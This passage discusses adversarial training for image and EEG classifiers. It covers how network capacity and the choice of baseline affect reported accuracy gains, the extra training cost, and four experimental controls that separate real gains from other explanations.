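A network needs spare capacity to fit attacked inputs as well as clean ones. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST with TRADES, at a setting that strongly favoured robustness. The smaller network's clean test accuracy fell from 99.20% to 97.54%. Its training accuracy was also only 97.50%, so overfitting was not the cause. The larger network's clean test accuracy rose from 99.51% to 99.59%, a difference of eight test images that could be chance. Larger EfficientNets and larger EEG decoders also did better under strong attacks. Capacity alone is not enough, since large networks still lose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

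The size of a gain also depends on the ordinary model used for comparison. With adversarial training, the larger maxout network gained 0.36 points over the same network trained ordinarily, but only 0.16 over the smaller ordinary network, which overfitted less. Most of ABAT's lead over ordinary training on unaligned trials came from alignment. AdvProp added slightly less to a network that already used AutoAugment. If the baseline is poorly regularised or uses unaligned data, a developer may be able to get the same gain more easily without attacks.

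Attacks add computation to every update. Chen and colleagues used ten PGD steps in ABAT and trained every model for the same 100 epochs. Each ABAT update therefore needs about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. The extra computation hardly matters for a decoder as small as EEGNet, but it does for a large network.

Adversarial training can offset some of its extra computation by reducing the computation needed when the network is in use. Xie and colleagues report that an EfficientNet-B6 trained with AdvProp was 0.3 points more accurate than an ordinary B7, with about half the computation per image. With five attack steps, training the B6 would take about three and a half times as much computation as training the B7. The extra training is worthwhile if the network will classify enough images for the savings to make up for it.

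### Controls for a claimed gain

A claim that adversarial training improved accuracy is much stronger if the comparison model uses the same preprocessing, normalisation and regularisation. Four further controls address the other common explanations for a gain.

1. **Random noise of equal size.** For FGSM, a suitable control adds +ε or −ε at random to each entry. The experimenter should also tune the noise separately. Virtual adversarial training passed this test on images. Rotations did not, as Raghunathan and colleagues found when they trained one CIFAR-10 network on random rotations and shifts and another on the worst of ten. Clean accuracy was 95.1% with random changes and 95.0% with the worst ones, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Choosing the worst did improve robust accuracy, from 67.7% to 73.9%.

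2. **Equal training time.** The ordinary model should receive as many gradient computations as the attacked one, through more epochs or a larger network. Longer training can overfit, so the fair comparison is with the best ordinary model that the same budget allows, chosen on validation data. Fast AdvProp, which matched the computation of ordinary training, gained very little on clean images.

3. **A perturbation size chosen on validation data.** Experimenters should fix ε before they look at the test results. For EEG, they could choose it on sessions or people set aside from the training data. The best results for AdvProp and ABAT did not meet this standard. If several values of ε work about equally well, the choice matters little, so the results for all of them are worth publishing.

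4. **Attacks adapted to the defence.** A claim of better robustness needs new attacks on the finished model, including any alignment or normalisation step. The hardened quantum decoder had a new weak point that the old attack missed, and the CIFAR-10 network with fully shared normalisation looked robust only under PGD. A developer who uses attacks only to raise clean accuracy, and makes no claim about security, can leave this control out.
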